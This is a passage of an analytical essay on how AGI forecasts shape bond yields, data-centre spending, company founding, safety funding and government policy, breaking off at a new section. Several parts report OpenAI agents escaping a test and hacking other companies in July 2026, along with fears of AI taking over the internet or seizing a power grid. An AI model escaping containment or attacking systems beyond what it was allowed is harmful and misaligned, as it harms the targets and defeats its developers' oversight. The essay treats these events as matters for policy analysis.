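All 30 releases were of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 24 closed releases with 23 releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. For all 47 together, the change was close to zero.

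An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study implied that the model releases of 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a puzzlingly large drop when yields averaged about 4.25 percent. If open releases pushed yields back up, the total effect was much smaller. But open and closed models use similar technology, so investors cannot have been reacting only to AI progress.

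Björkegren suggests, as one possibility among several, that investors may have been reacting to who would profit. Large technology companies can pay for much of their AI from their own cash, but an open model lets thousands of other firms build AI products. Many of those firms would have to borrow, which would raise interest rates. Björkegren also warns that release dates might coincide with other market news by chance.

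The rise around open releases was also less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. In contrast to the first study, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. The split in the table above may therefore depend on leaving out open models.

Even a perfect event study of AI releases could not isolate the effect of expectations, because a release both shows what a laboratory has built and gives evidence of what laboratories may build next. Traders who buy bonds after trying GPT-5 are reacting to the product and revising their forecasts at the same time. Publishing a forecast without a product would be a cleaner event, but other news can coincide with it. *AI 2027* appeared the day after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, which sent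 markets falling around the world.

The response of bond yields to expectations about AI probably has little effect on AI development. According to the Italian news report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. An interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower would have saved them about $218 million a year, which is trivial compared with the scale of what they were building.

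### How much companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending by the four largest builders of data centres. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how their spending plans for 2026 changed during the year.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
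|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft lowered its figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the cut does not suggest doubt about demand. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars together.

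Not all of this spending is for AI. Only $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business, AWS, and some of that serves ordinary websites and databases.

Not all of the investment rests on forecasts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute it to both current and expected demand. Company accounts rarely separate the two. Wachter and Wachter based their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's own chips. When Amazon builds a data centre to fill these orders, it is responding to existing demand. But OpenAI and Anthropic ordered the capacity because they expect customers of their own, so the investment may still depend on their forecasts.

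### Working back from spending to beliefs

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies are not wasting money, and ask how productive AI would have to become for the spending to be worthwhile. In 2022, before the boom, the four companies and Oracle invested $155 billion. If computing equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and this spending only replaced what wore out, they owned $620 billion of equipment. Wachter and Wachter put total investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion.

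In their model, a company whose equipment becomes x times as productive wants x times as much of it. It must replace the first year's wear ($155 billion), expand its stock from 620 to 620x, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. In billions of dollars:

155 + 620(x − 1) + 3 × 155x = 2,452

The solution is x ≈ 2.7, so on these assumptions the spending makes sense only if AI-related productivity has risen to 2.7 times its former level. That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP growth over the years to 2030.

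Their more dramatic figures depend on an extra assumption that another jump of the same size has a 50 percent chance of happening in 2029 and again in 2030. If both jumps happen, the added growth is 58 points. They chose 50 percent to express maximum uncertainty and did not derive it from the spending data.

Even the figure of 2.7 relies heavily on expectations. About three quarters of the $2,452 billion is spending that the companies or the researchers forecast for 2026 and 2027. If spending in 2027 fell back to the 2025 level of $381 billion, the same equation would give about 2.0. The calculation also measures only managers' beliefs, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble. Each company may also be building for a market share that they cannot all win.

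### What the boom has done to the American economy

Early in 2026, economists disagreed about how much of America's economic growth in 2025 came from AI investment. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) gives estimates of 92 percent, 39 percent and, from Goldman Sachs, "basically zero". President Trump's advisers cited the high figures to argue against regulating AI, while critics saw them as evidence that the economy had become dangerously dependent on it.

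Much of the disagreement was about imports. Computers and parts, many of them from Asia, make up about three quarters of the cost of a data centre. If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, $75 million of it on foreign equipment, the project directly adds only $25 million to GDP. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI-related products rose from 15 percent of American imports in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025.

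Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what GDP would have been without the AI boom. By this estimate, building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent when the effect of rising share prices is included. The simulation leaves out any gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are real but small so far.

The share-price effect is an unusually direct feedback from expectations. Investors expect AI companies to earn large profits, so the shares rise, and shareholders who feel richer spend more on cars and restaurants years before those profits arrive. This effect accounts for about half of the effect on GDP in Furman's simulation. If the investment stopped and the share gains vanished, GDP in the model would lose roughly what it had gained, and the fall would be faster than the rise.

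### How expected demand pays for capacity

A forecast of AI demand can help bring about that demand only if somebody first pays for the computers. Until recently, the largest companies could do so from their profits. According to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), which cites a Reuters analysis, five of the largest companies had $556.9 billion of capital spending in the first nine months of 2026, exceeding the $542.9 billion of cash their businesses generated for the first time since 2011. They have to cover the difference from savings or by persuading lenders or new shareholders to provide the money.

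In an invented example, a builder has $2 billion and wants to put up a $10 billion data centre. An AI laboratory signs a contract to rent it for five years at $3 billion a year, although it does not yet earn that much. A bank lends the builder $5 billion because of the contract, and the builder borrows the other $3 billion from a chip maker to buy that company's chips. The laboratory uses the new computers to train a better model, attracts more customers and earns $4 billion a year. It pays the rent, the builder repays the loans, and everyone's forecast was correct. The data centre would not have been built without that forecast, and the laboratory would have had far fewer customers.

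Optimism about AI can lead companies to build data centres, but it doesn't ensure that people will pay for what runs on them. If the laboratory earns only $1 billion a year, the same arrangement spreads the losses. The laboratory cannot pay the rent, so the builder cannot repay the loans. The chip maker loses the money it lent and its next order. The bank then refuses to finance other data centres, including some that would have had paying customers.

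Real companies use all three kinds of finance. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, describes Meta's plan to sell $95 billion of securities with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Such support helps a customer buy more chips, but it can make demand look stronger than it is because part of the money comes from the seller's side.

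Long contracts are larger still. Fitzgerald reports that by the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion for leases that had not yet started and other obligations. Meta is paying a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. These commitments give suppliers the confidence to expand, but make it harder for Alphabet or Meta to change their plans if the expected customers don't come.

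Large technology companies are also taking on more debt. LaC News24 cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that their borrowing will grow by another $400 billion in 2027. If a data centre proves unnecessary, the company has wasted the money it spent, and if it borrowed that money, it must also keep paying interest.

### Is it a bubble?

In *bubbel trubbel*, a discussion published by Krugman (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein called the boom "probably a bubble" because spending has run so far ahead of plausible earnings. According to his figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*, the industry has spent more than $1 trillion since 2024 and plans to spend about $6 trillion through 2030. Its revenue is just under $300 billion, and he thinks it needs $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment. The consultancy Capital Economics also puts the necessary revenue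 at $2 trillion by the early 2030s. In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026), its economist Stephen Brown said that reaching this level "seems very unlikely".

Furman pointed out that people can switch easily from one AI model to another, whereas Google's search engine took about 90 percent of its market. Competition may therefore keep AI prices low and pass most of the benefit to users. AI could then transform the economy and still be a bad investment for the companies that built it, so a crash in their shares would not show that the technology had failed or that AGI was far away. Furman was less sure than Bernstein that there was a bubble, and recalled calling Tesla a bubble in 2017.

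The best reply to the bubble argument is that customers are already paying. Finance.ua reports that AWS's revenue grew 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and LaC News24 reports that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48 percent. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none of whom planned to cut their AI budgets. Carollo and colleagues found that AI use was growing rapidly among consumers and businesses, although most businesses still used it lightly or not at all.

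At 40 percent growth a year, $300 billion of revenue would become $2 trillion in a little under six years, around 2032. That is close to the deadline Capital Economics sets, so the two sides disagree more about how long such growth can last than about the present. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes AWS can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. However, cloud revenue is an imperfect guide to what people will pay for AI. Some of it comes from services unrelated to AI, and some from AI laboratories, which may be paying with investors' money.

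PYMNTS reports that 52 percent of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16 percent wanted companies to increase their capital spending. The expectation of a cut could also help cause one. Of the five companies, only Microsoft covered its latest quarter's spending from its operating cash, and the other four would have to slow their spending if enough investors refused to finance them.

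## Documented cases in industry, research and government

Letters, interviews and company plans sometimes show which forecast a person read, whereas market prices cannot because they combine the beliefs of many people. In a convincing case, somebody cites a forecast and then does something they had not already planned, and the forecast explains the action better than anything else does. Timing is often the easiest thing to check. If a minister quotes an AGI forecast in March to defend a budget she settled in January, the forecast did not change her spending.

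### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published an article arguing that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. In a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, he recalled noticing only while writing the article that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He extended the trend for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000, with little idea how accurate this would be, since his argument did not need precision. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

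The revised forecast was very accurate. According to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, Intel's 4004 chip had 2,300 transistors and one of its 2014 chips had over 5 billion. The 4004 went on sale in 1971, so the count doubled about 21 times in 43 years, or about once every two years.

Moore thought the forecast was partly self-fulfilling. Companies knew they had to keep pace with it to remain competitive, so they "put the effort in to make it happen". He joked that the forecast was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese chip industry. Until then the business had seemed to move in random directions, which did not suit Japanese companies' top-down planning. Once they saw that each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, they knew what to build next.

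A shared schedule also helps companies that depend on one another. A chip maker cannot produce smaller transistors until other firms have developed the machines and materials, and those firms will not pay for the work unless they expect chip makers to buy the results. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and his closest associates dealt with this by promoting Moore's law throughout the industry and setting up national and then international roadmaps, which set the direction and pace of innovation. This account is stronger evidence than Moore's remark because it identifies who used the forecast and how. It also makes the law look more like a business plan than a prophecy, because it argues that Moore designed the law partly to sell Intel's chips and beat its competitors.

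Gordon Moore was uncomfortable with the term "Moore's law" for a long time. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* asks whether he also created that future. In it, he says he relaxed once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". Belief in the law cannot explain the doublings before 1965, because nobody had yet stated it, but it probably helped keep later doublings regular.

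Physics made the doublings possible. The Economist explains that smaller transistors switch faster and use less power, so chip makers could add more of them without generating more heat. An industry roadmap could not have made aircraft double in speed every two years, even though airlines would have liked that.

The cost of keeping pace with Moore's law kept rising. In 1997 Intel was spending about $2.5 billion a year on research and development, roughly a tenth of the industry's total, and a new factory could cost a similar amount. Moore expected progress to slow eventually because materials are made of atoms, but heat became a problem before that. The Christian Science Monitor's *Moore's law is coming to an end. Blame quantum uncertainty* reports that in 2004 chip makers stopped raising clock speeds and began putting several processors on each chip.

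By 2014 the chip industry acknowledged in its own roadmap that companies could no longer keep up with Moore's law. In the next edition, MIT Technology Review reported, it expected shrinking transistors to stop being worthwhile by 2021. Chip makers nevertheless went on producing denser chips after that date, so the forecast did not end the shrinking, just as the industry's earlier belief in Moore's law had not sustained it indefinitely.

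An AGI timeline gives companies much less specific guidance than Moore's law did. An equipment maker could use Moore's law to work out what size of transistor to prepare for and when. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" may persuade the same company to spend more, but it does not specify what to build.

### Promises that become obligations

Sociologists have a general account of how expectations about a technology affect present decisions. In 1993 the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described how engineers make promises about a technology to win support, and how those promises become requirements once others accept them. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review of the field by Mads Borup and colleagues, treats expectations as part of how a technology develops, because expectations attract money and people and give each participant a role.

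Suppose a researcher tells a foundation that AI will design a useful drug within five years. The foundation starts a programme, two universities hire staff for it, and a rival group applies for the next round of grants. By the third year the researcher has doubts, but the promise is now a contract milestone and a dozen salaries depend on it, so she keeps working towards it and defends it in public. This can happen without anyone lying, whether or not the drug eventually works.

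A vague promise can survive disappointment better than a precise one. If a method fails to produce a promised drug, for example, the researcher can still say that it will design better batteries. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) takes this point from later work by van Lente and colleagues and applies it to AGI. Few promises are broader than a machine that can do any intellectual task, but this one has become an obligation in at least one case. The paper cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once it generated at least $100 billion in profits.

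### Is AGI "deep hype"?

Ordinary hype rises around a new product and fades within a few years if the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves defines "deep hype" as a longer-lasting kind, based on promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check them now. The paper lists nine uncertainties that sustain it. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

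Uncertain dates for the arrival of advanced AI are especially useful to promoters, because an early date gives investors a reason to hurry and the possibility of a late one gives a company that has not delivered an excuse. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

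Belsunces Gonçalves connects these promises to investments such as Microsoft's $10 billion agreement with OpenAI in January 2023 and OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025. The link is plausible, since OpenAI named AGI as a goal of the 2025 round. But Microsoft signed two months after the release of ChatGPT, so it may have been paying for a product that was already a success. The paper recognises that such successes make AGI more believable, but does not try to separate their effect on investors from that of the promises. It also wrongly states that a public letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training came after a Senate hearing in May 2023, when the letter was published in March.

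Belsunces Gonçalves writes that deep hype often attracts investment "without delivering tangible progress" and calls AGI technically unfeasible. The main reply is that measured progress has been large. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by April 2026 an Anthropic model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. By June another AI was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release.

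Forecast dates for AGI have also mostly moved closer. Sarma and colleagues found that over five years, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all shifted towards earlier dates. If the forecasts were deep hype, the expected date would instead recede as each deadline approached. Some forecasters, including the team behind AI 2027, have moved their dates later. But that team's forecasts can be publicly proven wrong, and it has bet on them. Kokotajlo and colleagues will pay a sceptic $100 if no AI counts as a superhuman coder by the end of 2028.

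AI companies may be exaggerating how soon advanced AI will arrive in order to raise money, even though their systems keep improving. Nineteenth-century promoters sold shares in railway lines that never made a profit, even though the technology worked. It is much harder to argue that expectations alone have kept the AI industry going, as they did Ponzi's scheme.

### Warnings that helped start AI companies

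Frightening forecasts can attract money and talent, just as hopeful ones can. In 2014, Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

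Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Its founding announcement warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly. The announcement gave no date for human-level AI, because AI's history had been so surprising. It argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

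OpenAI's founding is a well-documented case. The founders warned about Google's lead in AI before they acted, and a desire for money alone would not easily explain why they chose a non-profit. But they may also have had other motives, such as scientific ambition or dislike of Google, and AI research was already attracting investment. OpenAI has since taken investors' money and become one of Google's strongest competitors. The warning about Google's lead therefore helped produce a race, much like benevolent preemption in the strategic models.

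Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that he had come to think the size of the risk depended on the choices of those who build AI, and that a careful company could set an example others would have to follow. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same year.

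Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but nobody can test this against what would have happened if the people most worried about AI had stayed out of the industry. Capable AI might have arrived later, or at about the same time from companies that cared less about safety.

### How timelines change safety work

Timelines can also change which safety work people fund. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, wrote that there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and gave this as one reason for making AI risks a major priority that year. A 10 percent chance was enough for him because he thought the stakes were very high and few other funders were interested.

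In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, shifted its priority from technical research to policy and public communication, because it thought research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. This judgement depends on how long safety research will take as well as how soon advanced AI will arrive.

A funder's choice can depend heavily on when she expects AGI. Suppose a ten-year research programme would prevent 10 units of harm and a monitoring tool that takes two years to build would prevent 3, but each only if it is finished before AGI arrives. Suppose also that AGI is certain to be more than two years away. A funder who sees a 60 percent chance that AGI is more than ten years away expects the programme to prevent 6 units, so she chooses it. If she lowers that chance to 20 percent, she expects it to prevent only 2 units and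 should fund the tool instead. The two options are equal at 30 percent, so two funders with the same goal may support different work if their estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure.

Progress in AI can also make extra time more valuable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. It compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who once thought slowing down was pointless but changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents were speeding up the best safety researchers. The commenter now thinks six extra months could be decisive.

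These are people's own explanations of their choices. Karnofsky's colleagues had been discussing AI risk before he published his estimate, so their interest may have led to the forecast as much as the forecast led to the grants.

### AI 2027 in Washington

*AI 2027* was meant to reach people in power, and it reached at least one. In May 2025, the month after it appeared, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it and was worried about the dangers. But when Douthat asked whether the United States might ever have to pause AI development, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

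Kokotajlo had feared that readers would respond this way, but the scenario probably did not give Vance the idea. In a speech in Paris that February, two months before the scenario came out, Vance had already said that building, not worrying about safety, would win the AI future. The interview shows that the scenario reached him but gives no sign that it changed any decision.

In April 2025, two weeks after Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. The writers took this as a sign that the administration could listen to good advice on AI, though they did not claim that the advice was theirs. The government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, however, and may have been preparing this decision for months. It allowed H20 sales again later in 2025.

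Later that year Kokotajlo said he now expected AGI after 2027. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that this angered Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, who felt misled. Marcus, who had always thought the scenario was fiction that helped AI companies raise money, argues that the United States had built its whole national policy on a fantasy about AGI. But he does not identify a decision that officials would have made differently without *AI 2027*. His main evidence is that its arguments resembled Washington's talking points and were popular on podcasts he thinks the White House follows.

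Krishnan's reaction, if Marcus describes it fairly, shows a drawback of putting a year in the title. The forecasters' median dates had always been later than 2027, but a busy official would remember the year in the title. A forecaster who seems to have been wrong will find it harder to get attention for the next warning, even if the revision was small. Marcus's own forecast may also prove wrong. He wrote that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. By September 2026, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

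### The July 2026 letter

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking governments to prepare for a slowdown. The table shows the main steps.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents escaped a test and hacked other companies |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
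| September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes principles for a law and announces steps by Anthropic |

The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not yet ask anyone to slow down. It bases this request on a forecast that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results once AI research is automated, which AI companies believe they could be close to achieving. The letter adds that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

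By the evening of publication, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. These shares rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI also supported it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, both companies endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

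The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the effects of expectation and experience are hard to separate. The letter does not mention the incident, and Anthropic had asked for something similar seven weeks earlier, so the idea did not come from the incident. But the incident may well have persuaded more people to sign. Signers gave both kinds of reason. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI cited experts who consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, while a colleague wrote that "recent events" had shown that alignment needed more resources.

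Before the incident, Mowshowitz's forecast was enough for him to favour building the tools for a slowdown, but he thought it too early to force AI companies to use them. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI might have to stop and fix its models, and that other companies should check whether they needed to do the same. State lawmakers who wrote to the AI companies in September also relied on observed behaviour. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they call the incident "a warning shot to us all" and urge the companies to coordinate their pace.

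The employees' letter, itself prompted by forecasts of AI, also changed a forecast. Kokotajlo had estimated the probabilities of several ways in which governments and companies might handle advanced AI. He made these estimates more optimistic on the day the letter came out, largely because of it.

Government action since then has partly matched the request. Amodei mentions a US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that encourages companies to give outside evaluators access. The letter and the hacking incident may both have contributed to these steps, and the incident gave officials an obvious reason to want a hotline.

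### A speed limit for AI research

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, each combining an observation with a forecast. AI had already begun to speed up AI research, and he feared this would get out of control. OpenAI's agents had already attacked other companies, and although the damage was small, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, then seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

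Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would follow its first proposal and adopt such evaluators too. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says he did so within a day. The influence is clearer here than in most cases because Altman named the essay he was answering and promised the same measure.

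In November Amodei set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that finished training a more capable model would have to study it for 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei compares the delay to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. He still opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

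Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the proposed law's waiting period for itself, with an exception for safety research. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that, once AI can improve itself, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability. On that assumption, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months if every company obeyed it.

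The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. If so, it is one of the clearest examples of an AI company giving up valuable time because of an expectation. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

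It is less clear that the delay changed when advanced AI will arrive. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google or another company reaches the next level of capability first, Anthropic's delay will have changed which company gets there first, and perhaps how carefully it does so, but will hardly have changed the date. If rivals copy the delay, as Altman copied the evaluators, the effect on the date could be larger.

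### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, thinks warnings about advanced AI serve the companies that issue them. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering" to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. In August 2026 he compared proposed pre-release testing of models to a queue at a motor vehicle office, and predicted that China would win while American companies waited.

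Part of his case concerns fixed costs. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of revenue from a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 25% from a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Townhall adds that Amodei's September essay does not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its sales grew. It also points out that investors in Anthropic have funded organisations that campaign for regulation. Sacks denies that METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, is independent of Anthropic.

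In a post of 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without asking for permission, because their two companies set the pace of the whole industry. He thought they had ordinary business reasons to be careful after the July incident, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to lawsuits, and customers dislike unpredictable products. These reasons are a serious alternative explanation for the evaluators and the training delay.

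His advice works only if nobody else can overtake the two companies. Google's run of new models makes that doubtful, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are only 6 to 12 months behind in most cases. A company that slows down alone may lose, like the careful team in the race model. That is why the letter's signers asked for the government's help.

A forecaster's motive is a poor guide to whether the forecast is true. Anthropic may sincerely expect dangerous AI and also profit from rules based on that expectation. The details of a law are better evidence of regulatory capture. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, the plan would let the government block a model's training and internal use as well as its sale. That would be a real burden on a leading company, but the plan would restrain Anthropic much less if the officials and evaluators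 who enforced it came from the company's own circle. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

### Do distant risks crowd out present harms?

Academic critics share some of these suspicions but draw the opposite conclusion about regulation. They want governments to do more about harms AI already causes, such as biased policing and the growing power of large technology companies, and they fear that long-range forecasts distract governments from these harms.

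Bareis and colleagues searched two databases in September 2024 and examined 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Few of the papers considered who owns AI systems or how institutions would respond. Bareis and colleagues ask regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the conditions it would require. For example, a scenario in which AI seizes a power grid assumes that somebody has connected AI to the grid, and a government can regulate that connection today.

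Two cases have been cited as evidence that expectations about advanced AI influence policy. In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI that the Center for AI Safety had published that May. The Center also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, including harm from models that did not yet exist. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

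These examples show that forecasts entered speeches and bills, but they do not show that measures against present harms were dropped as a result. In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act, which includes rules for systems that companies already use to select job applicants and banks use to assess borrowers. Survey experiments described earlier also found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms. But people can worry about several harms at once, while legislators have limited time, so forecasts could still divert a parliament's attention from present harms. Researchers could test this by comparing the hearings, staff and money devoted to present and predicted harms before and after the warnings of 2023.

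People who worry about long-range risks reply that many of the same measures address both those risks and present harms. Outside testing can reveal a biased model as well as a deceptive one, and Amodei's list of dangers includes cyberattacks and economic disruption alongside loss of control. They can also point out that an AI system attacking companies against its developers' wishes was still speculative when Bareis and colleagues searched the databases, and that it had happened less than two years later.

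## Acting on forecasts compared with acting on observed outcomes

Until July 2026, people who wanted rules against AI systems that attack companies had to argue from forecasts and laboratory tests. Then OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers, and officials could point to an actual incident. An observed outcome is harder to dispute than a forecast, but it is available only after someone has been harmed.

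| | Acting on a forecast | Acting on an observed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Can begin years before the event | Begins after the event, or after an early sign of it |
| Usual mistake | Preparing for something that never comes | Preparing too little or too late |
| Undoing a mistake | Possible if the action is reversible | Impossible if the harm is permanent |
| Chance to learn | Poor, because the action can hide whether the forecast was right | Good if the events are small and frequent |

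A council can wait to see which junctions have accidents before installing traffic lights, because there are many junctions and the lights take only weeks to put up. A coastal town that waited for a flood before building a sea wall would learn just as much, but too late to save its houses.

### When acting early pays

A government can train a team to deal with AI-run cyberattacks for $30 million. Without the team, a wave of attacks would do $200 million more damage. If the probability of such a wave is p, waiting costs $200p million on average, so training the team now is cheaper if p is above 15 percent.

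Waiting looks better if the government might get a warning, such as a smaller attack abroad, in time to train the team in a hurry for $60 million. If half of all waves come with a warning, the average cost of waiting falls to 130p and the threshold rises to 23 percent. The table also includes cases with false warnings, in which a government that will never face an attack still has a 10 percent chance of being misled into spending the $60 million.

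| Situation | Acting early is cheaper if p is above |
|---|---|
| No warning | 15% |
| Warning before half of all waves | 23% |
| The same, with false alarms | 19% |
| Warning before nine in ten waves | 41% |
| The same, with false alarms | 35% |
| No warning, but $20 million of the early spending is recoverable if no attack comes | 6% |

In the last row, the decision is easier to reverse because the team can do other useful work if no attack comes, so the government needs much less confidence in the forecast before it acts.

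The thresholds also depend on the size of the loss, which is often the least certain number. If officials estimate the loss at $20 billion instead of $200 million, acting early is worthwhile once the probability reaches 0.15 percent. Sarma and colleagues describe the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. They object that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any precaution. The harms of excessive precaution are also easy to overlook. Rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, or block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged.

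### Which policies depend on the date

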